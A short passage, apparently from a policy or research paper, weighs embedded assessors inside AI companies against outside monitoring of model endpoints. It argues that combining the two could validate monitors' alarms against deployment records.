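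Embedded assessors could cover most of what public queries miss, such as internal deployments, chat products and safeguards that act on whole accounts. They could also find out why an endpoint changed, which outside monitors have rarely been able to do. But they work only where a company invites them, and the company controls their access. Most of the suspected changes in the field studies were at smaller hosts, which have less reason to invite assessors.

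Outside monitoring and embedded assessment would also improve each other. The field studies had no record of real changes to check their alarms against. An embedded assessor with the deployment records could compare them with an outside monitor's alarms to find which recorded changes the monitor can't detect. An alarm with no matching record would suggest either a false alarm or a gap in the company's records.
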